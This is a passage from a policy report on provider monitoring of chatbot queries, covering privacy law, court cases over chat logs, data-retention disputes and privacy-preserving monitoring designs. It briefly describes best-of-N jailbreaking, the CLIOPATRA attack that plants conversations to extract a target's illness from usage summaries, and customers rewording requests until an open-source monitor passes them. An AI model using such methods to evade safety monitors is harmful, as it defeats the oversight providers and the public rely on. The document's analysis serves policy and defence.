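A duty to report might also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts. Since a California court's *Tarasoff* ruling in 1976, many US states have required therapists to act when a patient threatens someone. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn had increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have become less open, or therapists may have avoided the most dangerous ones. This is a single study, and it looked at therapists rather than chatbots. But ChatGPT directs people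 in distress to crisis lines and encourages them to talk to someone they trust, which it can't do if they stop confiding in it.

A narrow duty to report would avoid some of these problems. It could apply only after a human reviewer concluded that a particular person probably intended serious harm, and the law could punish only deliberate failures to report. The provider would have to send the model's replies along with the user's messages, and the police would have to tell the provider what they found so that it could adjust its criteria. Such a law would have covered the Florida analyst, whom OpenAI reported anyway. It might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker, because OpenAI decided, after its staff read the attacker's chats, that they did not show a credible plan.

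## What privacy is at stake, and what does the law protect?

Queries reveal information about the people who write them, while training records mostly describe a company's work, such as how many chips it used and for how long. One account's history might contain a list of symptoms, a draft divorce petition, a question about a protest and an employer's unpublished sales figures. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more than email or social media posts. Nearly half had still discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third their finances.

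A doctor or lawyer who hears such things has a professional duty to keep them secret. Christakis (2026) compared five major chatbots in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and found that no similar duty applies to them. Users have to rely on general privacy law and the promises in each company's terms.

### Exposure, leaks and reuse

Monitoring can harm innocent people in four ways. Staff may read their chats, outsiders may obtain them, someone may use them for a new purpose, and people may stop asking certain questions for fear of these things. A remedy for one harm can fail to address the others. For example, strong security keeps thieves out of a database but doesn't stop an employee who has permission to read it.

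Abuse detection can expose users' chats to staff, because most of the chats a classifier flags are harmless and a reviewer may have to read them to find that out. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot repeatedly saw personal data, including phone numbers and email addresses, and that two saw selfies. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what personal information contractors see.

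Chat histories can leak without a break-in. In 2025 a researcher collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that Google had indexed, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Users had ticked a box to make these conversations discoverable, an option OpenAI then removed. Earlier that year the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories that users had not chosen to make public.

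The best recent evidence about reuse is *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based on leaked documents and real prompts. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate ChatGPT's replies to improve its answers, not to look for abuse. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

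Someone might accept that a company reads a few suspicious chats for safety and still object to this. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action saying that OpenAI misled them about review by "strangers". In an earlier privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had consented, because its terms say that it may disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). That argument may succeed in court, but a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

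### Do people censor themselves?

Self-censorship is the hardest of the four harms to measure, because nobody can count the questions that people decided not to ask. The best study concerns online surveillance in general, not chatbots. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues ran an experiment with 827 people representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Over six weeks in 2023, participants each received 19 prompts, consisting of a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, there was a 70% chance that both would mention data collection. One ordinary article covered a new abortion ban in some US states, while the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps in case someone used the data against them. Participants thought the study was about news. They then answered questions about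 how comfortable they felt searching for the topic, giving an opinion on it or disclosing something personal.

People were less comfortable sharing opinions after an article about surveillance than after an ordinary one, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable searching were 13% lower, and their odds of feeling comfortable disclosing something were 23% lower. If 60% of people would otherwise have felt comfortable searching, a 13% fall in the odds would reduce that to about 57%.

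These effects are small, but each came from reading a single article, and it is unclear whether they accumulate. People who happened to get more surveillance articles were not reliably less comfortable overall, but most participants got about 13 of the 19, so an effect could easily go undetected in this comparison. The study also measured stated comfort more than behaviour. Festic and colleagues left out two of the 19 topics because the surveillance versions had not made people feel more watched.

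Older studies looked at what people did after the press revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. Festic and colleagues cite one that found a drop in views of 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles, and another that found a drop in Google searches for sensitive terms across 41 countries. Neither study could rule out every other cause. In a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, Karpa (2025) found that a reminder of government surveillance reduced answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points. An assurance of privacy had no effect, which suggests that a provider's promise of privacy may not win back cautious users.

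There is much less evidence on chatbots. In a small study, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), several participants became more careful about what they typed after using a panel that pointed out private details. *PrivacySIM* (2026) draws on a survey of 277 chatbot users in which those who ran models on their own machines reported sharing most kinds of personal data more often. They may feel safer, or people with private things to discuss may be more likely to run their own models. Monitoring probably does make some people hold back, but nobody has measured how many, and Tran and colleagues' survey shows that a great many people confide in chatbots anyway.

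### When US police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches. Police usually need a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is probable cause to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe what police may look for. A subpoena is much easier to get, since a prosecutor can usually demand records relevant to an investigation without persuading a judge.

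Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as bank records or the numbers they dial. A strict application of the doctrine would leave every query unprotected, but the Court has been narrowing it. In *Carpenter* (2018), it held that police carry out a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location data from a phone company. *Chatrie v. United States* extended this to a few hours of location data held by a technology company, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

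In *Chatrie*, police investigating a bank robbery used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones near a place at a certain time. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie, who had opted into Google's location history, had no expectation of privacy. The majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

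The *Chatrie* ruling is about location, so courts still have to decide how far it applies to chats. A year of conversations reveals far more than a few hours of movements, and asking a chatbot for advice is becoming almost as ordinary as carrying a phone. A prosecutor could reply that a user deliberately types each prompt, whereas a phone records its location in the background. But people also type emails deliberately, and technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant for email since a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that it is protected. Before the ruling in *Chatrie*, Pfefferkorn predicted that it would not settle the matter for AI, because many lower courts had read the 2018 decision narrowly.

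Users' main protection is the Stored Communications Act, which Pfefferkorn reads as requiring a warrant for prompts and answers. OpenAI's policy also requires one. The policy of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is vaguer, mentioning a "subpoena, court order, or warrant", but Pfefferkorn notes that the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts.

The act also limits what a provider may volunteer to the government, with exceptions that include emergencies and the user's consent. Anthropic's privacy policy of July 2026 lets it share personal data with authorities when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for certain purposes. A company's policy can't override a statute, so the critical essay *Anthropic's New Privacy Policy* (2026) overstates the change when it argues that good faith has replaced a warrant. A prosecutor might, however, argue that users consented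 to disclosure by accepting the policy.

### Searching for a person from a prompt

A reverse warrant requires a company to identify the user behind a piece of data, whereas an ordinary warrant specifies the account. The first known federal warrant for OpenAI's user data was a reverse warrant, according to Stanford CIS (2025). The administrator of several child abuse sites had mentioned using ChatGPT in chats with an undercover agent and described particular prompts and answers. The government asked OpenAI to find the account behind them. It has since arrested a suspect, though it may have identified him by other means.

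This warrant sought one person, but Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account from a prompt can probably list every account that entered it. Police could then ask for everyone who asked how to make a pipe bomb, or everyone who asked where to get an abortion. She warns that once Google began to comply with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

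### Company searches and government searches

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. OpenAI can scan every chat for threats without probable cause, and police can generally use what it passes on. But a law requiring providers to search everyone's queries could make those providers government agents, and courts might then exclude the evidence from their searches.

After a company voluntarily searches a user's files, police can repeat that search without a warrant, but they need one to look further. Courts disagree about how this rule applies when only software has examined the files. In a 2021 case, Google's software had matched four email attachments to known child abuse images, but no employee had opened them for that report. A federal appeals court in California ruled that police needed a warrant to view them. Another appeals court had allowed a similar search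 the year before, reasoning that a match with a known image is almost certain to be right.

A classifier's score for a threatening chat is far less certain than an image match, so the more permissive ruling would be hard to apply to chats. A provider can avoid the problem by having an employee read the chat before sending it to the police. This protects the prosecution's evidence, but it also means that staff read more private chats.

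### Data protection and secret communications in the EU

EU law protects queries mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data. A provider needs a legal basis for using such data, such as the user's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. It may not reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Stricter rules apply to data that reveals someone's health, religion, political opinions or sex life, as chats often do. A provider could probably justify screening for serious abuse, but would need a separate justification for letting contractors read the same chats to improve a product. American law has no general equivalent to the GDPR.

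The ePrivacy Directive separately protects the secrecy of communications, including messages between people on apps such as WhatsApp. A conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside the directive's rules on messaging, because the user is not writing to another person. A chatbot in a group chat would be a harder case.

The EU's long dispute over scanning private messages is still the closest European precedent for compulsory scanning of queries. In July 2026 the EU reinstated a temporary exemption from the ePrivacy directive that lets messaging services voluntarily search for child sexual abuse material until 8 April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*. Members of the European Parliament had insisted in a vote on leaving out end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to the Parliament's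 *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The final version excludes encrypted apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Negotiations over a permanent law ended without a deal on 29 September, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* by Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the law.

A 2023 EU regulation on electronic evidence allows a judge in one member state to order a provider in another to hand over content for a criminal investigation. The crime must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The regulation covers services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, which arguably includes a chatbot that saves past conversations.

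### Chat logs in court

The largest demands for chat logs so far have come from newspapers and authors, not the police. In May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by the *New York Times* and others, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. The court reasoned that people who used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete the evidence, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The order took away the ability to delete chats from millions of people who had no part in the dispute.

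OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to preserve the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to TechRound. It also had to keep preserving data linked to websites that the plaintiffs had named.

The plaintiffs wanted to read the logs as well as preserve them, and asked for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). That was at most about 0.1% of the tens of billions of logs it keeps. OpenAI later resisted handing over the full 20 million, but on 5 January 2026 a district judge upheld the orders to produce them (Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)). In March a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88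 million output logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

Removing names and addresses makes such logs less dangerous, but other details in a chat can still identify its author. If someone writing about a failing marriage mentions being the only vet in a small town, anyone who lives there would know who wrote the message.

Another New York case tested whether chats with an AI model can be privileged, meaning that the other side may not see them. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work out his defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. At his home, FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the chats. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled in February that the documents were covered by neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product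 doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation.

Judge Rakoff rejected attorney-client privilege for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the chats were not confidential, because under its privacy policy Anthropic collected them, used them for training and might disclose them to others. Third, Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, though Rakoff called this a closer question because Heppner meant to show the results to his lawyers. The work-product claim failed because his lawyers had not asked him to prepare the documents. Rakoff suggested that privilege might have applied if they had told him to use Claude.

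The New York ruling leaves open whether the result would differ for a private AI tool or a provider with a stricter policy, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan reached a different result and protected the ChatGPT work of a woman who was representing herself. Her lack of a lawyer makes the two decisions easier to reconcile, because she had to prepare her own case. People who can't afford a lawyer are the most likely to ask a chatbot instead. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, still call the New York decision flawed and warn that it threatens the access to legal help that AI could provide.

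Rakoff also quoted the January ruling against OpenAI, which found that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they "voluntarily disclosed" to a company that routinely keeps them. Kagan rejected very similar reasoning about phone data four months later. *Chatrie* does not overrule either decision, because it concerns government searches rather than privilege or civil lawsuits, but it gives users a better argument in future cases.

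### How often governments ask

Government requests have risen recently from a very low base. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024 and about eleven times as many in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported none for the first half of 2025.

| Provider and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
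| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so OpenAI received about one content request for every six million weekly users in the first half of 2026. But one request can cover several accounts, and Anthropic's two content requests covered eight accounts in total. The table also leaves out US national security requests, whose numbers companies may publish only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such requests for the second half of 2025.

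Police can also get chats from a suspect's phone or computer, as the FBI did with Heppner, and those chats never appear in a provider's figures. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that the *Washington Post* found at least 12 US cases in two years in which chat histories served as evidence.

### The dispute over access

Civil-liberties advocates mostly accept that police may get a named suspect's chats with a warrant, but they object to searches that start with everyone's data. They argue that stored intimate data tends to be put to new uses, as Google's location records were, so companies should keep less of it and fight broad demands. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, welcomed *Chatrie* partly for this reason (EPIC (2026)).

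Providers side with privacy advocates against outside access to chats but want to keep their own. Where the law allows, OpenAI tells users about civil requests for their data before disclosing it, but it also defends its right to let contractors read chats. Providers can fairly point out that they have to process the text to answer it, and that a small team reading flagged chats under written rules intrudes less than the police would. These points justify safety review better than product improvement, which doesn't need any particular user's chats.

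Investigators value chats because people tell a chatbot what they are planning and why, which a bank record or a phone's location can only suggest. Damien Diggs, a former US attorney, expects many more warrants like the one in the child abuse case, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). From an investigator's point of view, a judge's approval is the proper safeguard, and a plan typed into ChatGPT deserves no more protection than one written in a notebook. Deleting logs sooner would also destroy evidence that could clear an innocent suspect.

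These arguments came into direct conflict in the investigation of pipe bombs planted near the Democratic and Republican headquarters on the eve of the 2021 Capitol riot. The Justice Department wanted the identities of hundreds of people who had looked up the two buildings on Google beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026). The bomber might well have been among them. Google had complied with earlier warrants in the case, but it fought this one in secret, arguing that the warrant would expose innocent people to scrutiny over political searches.

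## Can providers monitor without reading and keeping everything?

A provider can't leak or hand over text that it has already deleted, so the simplest way to protect users is to delete each query once the model has answered it. But deletion also removes the record a provider needs to notice misuse spread over several days. In 2026 this trade-off led to a dispute between Anthropic and many of its business customers. Newer methods try to reduce the trade-off by storing text where the provider's staff can't read it, or by showing staff only summaries. Users then don't have to trust the provider as much, but the provider misses some kinds of abuse.

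### What zero retention removes

When developers build on OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps logs of prompts, answers and classifier results for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. Approved customers can keep their text out of these logs, most completely through zero data retention.

Anthropic's retention rule depends on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models it considers a substantial step up in capability and potential harm. In late November 2026 these were Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the matching versions of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use. By default, Anthropic requires text from these models to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform. On Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock, customers have to switch retention on, and the text stays with the cloud company, according to Anthropic's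 *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, even when the contract specifies zero retention. Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers.

Screening at the moment of the query works as before, because classifiers examine the text while the model is processing it. But the provider loses the ability to look back at earlier queries. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter that judged queries separately, the filter would stop about 297 out of 300, but the attacker would still have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

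Stored scores might be enough to catch that attacker, since 297 blocked requests from one account look odd regardless of their content. They would help far less against someone who sends only innocuous-looking queries, such as the earlier series about a hospital's booking software, because none of those queries would score highly. With only scores, the provider also couldn't reread old text after a tip-off or run a better classifier over it. Anthropic's search for research linked to adversarial states, for example, depended on 30 days of stored text.

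Keeping queries for thirty days is also a compromise. If a biological weapons project lasted for months, the provider might delete the first queries before the later ones raised suspicion.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule on 9 June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers who had negotiated zero retention could keep it only by staying with older models. The company argued that it needed stored text to detect misuse spread over several sessions and accounts. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also reports that the company had seen criminals steal business customers' credentials. Someone using stolen credentials looks like the legitimate customer until their behaviour becomes unusual, and the provider needs a record of the customer's normal behaviour to notice the change.

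By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open text that an automated system had flagged, and each time they did, a log they could not alter recorded it.

Many customers accepted the purpose of storing their data but still couldn't use the models. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify clients and rewrite contracts. Rules also restrict who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so even a trustworthy reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to read them. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the new models. It also says that the storage violated GDPR requirements. However, GDPR allows a company to store data if it has a legal basis.

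*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed them. The retention rule therefore deprived the public of an independent measurement of the model, as well as losing Anthropic some business.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention for its most capable models, criticised recent releases that required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The next day, an Anthropic employee appeared to confirm plans for a similar system, The Stack reported. Anthropic announced it as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data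 Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic had designed the system with more than 100 customers, so the work probably began well before OpenAI's post.

In late November Anthropic still said it would introduce the new system in phases. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use all three versions of Fable with zero retention for their own internal business applications. Some products built on Claude may also extend the exemption to their business customers. Real-time classifiers still apply to this traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption.

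This exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's original argument. The company said that queries to models as capable as Fable 5 needed to be analyzed together, then let some customers use two successors without that analysis. Restricting the exemption to selected companies' internal work reduces the risk. Extending it to people who use the models through other products is riskier, because the scientists in the chikungunya case had reached Claude through companies with zero retention.

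OpenAI offers zero retention to approved customers, but it can withdraw this for a particular model and customer after giving written notice. It may then store the customer's text in encrypted form, without human review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it may instead keep text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. Anthropic, by contrast, retains text by default and exempts some customers.

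### Logs that the customer holds

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can store its queries in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. It sends any alert to the customer, whose staff read the text and decide what to do.

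Private Safety Processing works similarly, and OpenAI also offers to store the text, encrypted with the customer's keys. The main difference is that OpenAI receives part of each alert: the category and severity of the suspected misuse, but not the text. It can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer that appeals can choose to share the relevant text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that a wider launch would follow in September, and by November OpenAI's documentation listed both storage options.

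| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default for developers | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Anthropic's default for Fable 5.2, bought directly | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Fable 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock, default | AWS | AWS staff |
| Zero data retention | Nobody | Nobody |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | The customer | The customer's staff |
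| Private Safety Processing, with customer storage | The customer | The customer's staff |

Wherever the text is stored, the provider's software must decrypt it to scan it, so customers still have to trust that software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise about what employees can see from one about what the company's systems can see. When it appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria for a flag. The provider, in turn, has to trust customers to keep their logs intact and act on alerts.

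Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but customers that store their own logs pay their cloud company for storage and data transfer. Staff may cost more, since Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. A bank that sent a million queries a day would get 500 alerts if the system flagged 0.05% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's weapons classifier flagged real traffic in 2025. Reviewing those alerts at five minutes each would take about 42 hours. Alerts about patterns should be rarer than alerts about single queries, but each would probably take longer to investigate.

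Alerting the customer works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's key, because the victim wants to know, but it works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. If the people running the chikungunya platform had held such logs, they would have received the warnings about their own users. OpenAI's version is stronger here because OpenAI also gets a signal.

Separate logs also make it harder to connect attacks on different customers. The hacktivist who spent a month using stolen keys would have left only part of the campaign in each victim's account. A provider could compare the categories and times of alerts across customers, but it would have to ask each customer for the text. These systems also do not protect most individual users. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system does not cover consumer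 ChatGPT plans.

### Summaries that hide individuals

A provider that only wants to know how people use its model doesn't need to single anyone out. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic built for this purpose. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her new blood pressure tablets could be causing her headaches. A small language model writes a short description of her request, leaving out anything that identifies her. Software groups it with similar descriptions and discards any group with too few conversations or users. A larger model then writes a title and two sentences about each remaining group, and another model checks them for private details. Anthropic's researchers might see what percentage of conversations concern the side effects of medicines, but they wouldn't see her message.

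Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups design studies with it, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In more than half of the conversations it studied, according to Anthropic, the Stanford group found people handing over tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, a pattern that training records could not have shown.

The outside researchers never saw the conversations, but Claude read every one in the sample on Anthropic's servers, so users still had to trust Anthropic. To test the published summaries, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that they could not, though they did link one group to a popular open-source program. Anthropic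 plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

Clio performed much worse in a different test by Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026). In *CLIOPATRA*, they attacked their own copy of the system, using invented medical chats mixed with real ones from a public dataset. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to make the summaries reveal the target's illness. The attack worked for up to 65% of the targets, and the illnesses it extracted were almost always correct. Clio's automated privacy check missed major leaks.

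Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know when a study was sampling conversations or what question it was meant to answer. Annamalai and colleagues reply that if more researchers get access, more people will know a study's design, and that malicious users reportedly already send enormous numbers of conversations. Kairouz works at Google, which uses a competing system, but Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its response.

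Random sampling protects people more than either argument suggests. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from 250 million, or one in a thousand, and discards groups of fewer than 50. An attacker would have to send about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included. Sending more would not improve those odds. The attack would be much more dangerous if a provider summarised all its traffic.

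The summaries can also be wrong. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong, and nobody can read the originals to check. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run.

Clio's main limitation for catching abusers is that it deliberately omits groups of conversations below a minimum size, so a lone attacker's conversations would not appear. Anthropic therefore uses a different version for safety work, and a small number of authorised staff can link its results back to accounts, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*. That version helps enforcement because it does not keep users anonymous.

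### A mathematical limit on what leaks

Clio's privacy depends on how well several language models follow instructions, which is hard to guarantee. Google's *Urania* (2025) produces similar summaries with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what gets published. In its standard form, the limit applies to every possible set of published results:

probability with your record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

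A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and there is a 2% chance that the published summaries would mention kidney infections if the analysis left out your conversation. Including your conversation could raise that chance to at most about 5.4%. An observer who saw the mention would learn little about whether you had a kidney infection.

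*Urania* achieves this by using language models to extract keywords and then applying differentially private methods to group the conversations and count the keywords. These methods add random noise and suppress rare keywords. Unlike Clio's protections, the guarantee holds even if a language model behaves unexpectedly. Google has since applied the method to conversations with Nano Banana, its image generator. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes this work and reports that an attack designed to detect whether someone's data was present found minimal leakage. It overstates the guarantee when it says that the language model's revealing sensitive data is "impossible", because differential privacy limits the probability of a leak without reducing it to zero.

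The protection also depends on what counts as one record. If a record is a single conversation, someone who has fifty about the same illness gets a combined limit of 50ε, which may offer little protection. Protecting all of one person's conversations requires more noise, or a cap on how many the analysis uses. Either way, rare topics tend to vanish from the results. That suits research on common uses, but a government could not learn from the results whether three people were asking about nerve agents.

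### Monitoring that both sides sign

When a provider scans conversations for weapons research, customers can't easily check that it isn't also scanning for political opinions. The same classifier could do both after a small change to its instructions. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes to prevent this by running the monitoring inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

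A hospital and a provider might first write and sign a plan that specifies what to look for, such as requests for help making a virus more transmissible. The plan would also name the open-source language model that judges the text and limit the output, perhaps to a yes or no. The processor then produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded, which each side compares with the version it approved. The hospital encrypts its conversations so that only this program can decrypt them. If the provider later wants to search for something else, the program will not run that search until the hospital signs a new plan.

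The provider could store the encrypted conversations for weeks without being able to read them, which would let the program look for patterns across many queries. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the provider can ask enough questions, since thirty such answers can distinguish more than a billion possibilities (2³⁰). The plan should therefore also limit how often the provider may ask.

Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the seal, which attackers have sometimes broken by measuring a processor's timing or power use. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, says it is unclear whether these security assumptions are acceptable. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation ran correctly without revealing the data, would not rely on the hardware, but they slow inference by orders of magnitude.

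The protocol has run as a prototype, but it is unclear how well it would work on a large provider's traffic. Any change to the program changes its fingerprint, so a provider that found a serious flaw might have to wait for every customer's approval before fixing it. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems.

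Because the classifier is open source, malicious customers can also run it on their own computers, with no one watching, and reword a request until it passes. The system would miss any new form of misuse until both sides had agreed to look for it, and a malicious customer has good reason to refuse. The signed plan also controls only one monitor, and the provider could secretly run another on its main model, where the hospital's queries would still arrive in readable form.

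### Services that the provider cannot read

Sealing the main model as well would close that gap. The user's device encrypts each query so that only the sealed server can read it. The model answers inside the server, which encrypts the answer before sending it back. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, applies a similar idea to requests too demanding for an iPhone.

The operator of such a service sees little more than payments and computing use, as does a company that only rents out chips. Its staff can't review a suspicious conversation, and it has no readable text to give the police. This protects someone planning an attack as well as it protects the person with the blood pressure tablets.

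An operator can still screen encrypted queries by putting a classifier inside the sealed program, where it could block a dangerous answer or release a limited warning. Tetali argues that such technology can support strong safeguards without routine human access. But an operator can also leave the classifier out, and customers could use the processor's fingerprint to confirm that nobody was screening them.

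### Pressure to monitor less

In an August risk report quoted in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt the company if competitors didn't adopt something similar. OpenAI then advertised zero retention, and Anthropic exempted eligible customers less than three months after introducing the rule. Willing reads this as a sign that business customers are beginning to influence how providers design their safety systems.

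As providers compete, though, some monitoring has increased. Before Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's safety systems for zero-retention customers judged each exchange separately, so the new system monitors those customers more closely. Anthropic's planned system would also allow more monitoring than its zero-retention contracts did before June. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest sellers of monitored access, have moved towards nearly the same design, in which the customer holds the text and software looks for patterns.

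That design is still optional for the industry. Another company with a comparable model could offer zero retention and skip the analysis across queries. A hospital would have good reasons to choose that service, and so would someone whose queries would look like misuse if reviewed.

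## What could a regulator require, and against whom would it work?

A government could use query monitoring in four ways. It could collect statistics from providers, such as how many accounts each had banned for writing ransomware. It could require providers to report serious incidents, such as ransomware written with a model shutting down a hospital. It could require them to monitor to a set standard, for example by screening for requests to write ransomware. Or it could read the queries itself, by connecting its own computers to the providers' servers and searching for such requests. Most American and European rules on advanced models deal with incidents, while China already requires providers to monitor.

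### Statistics

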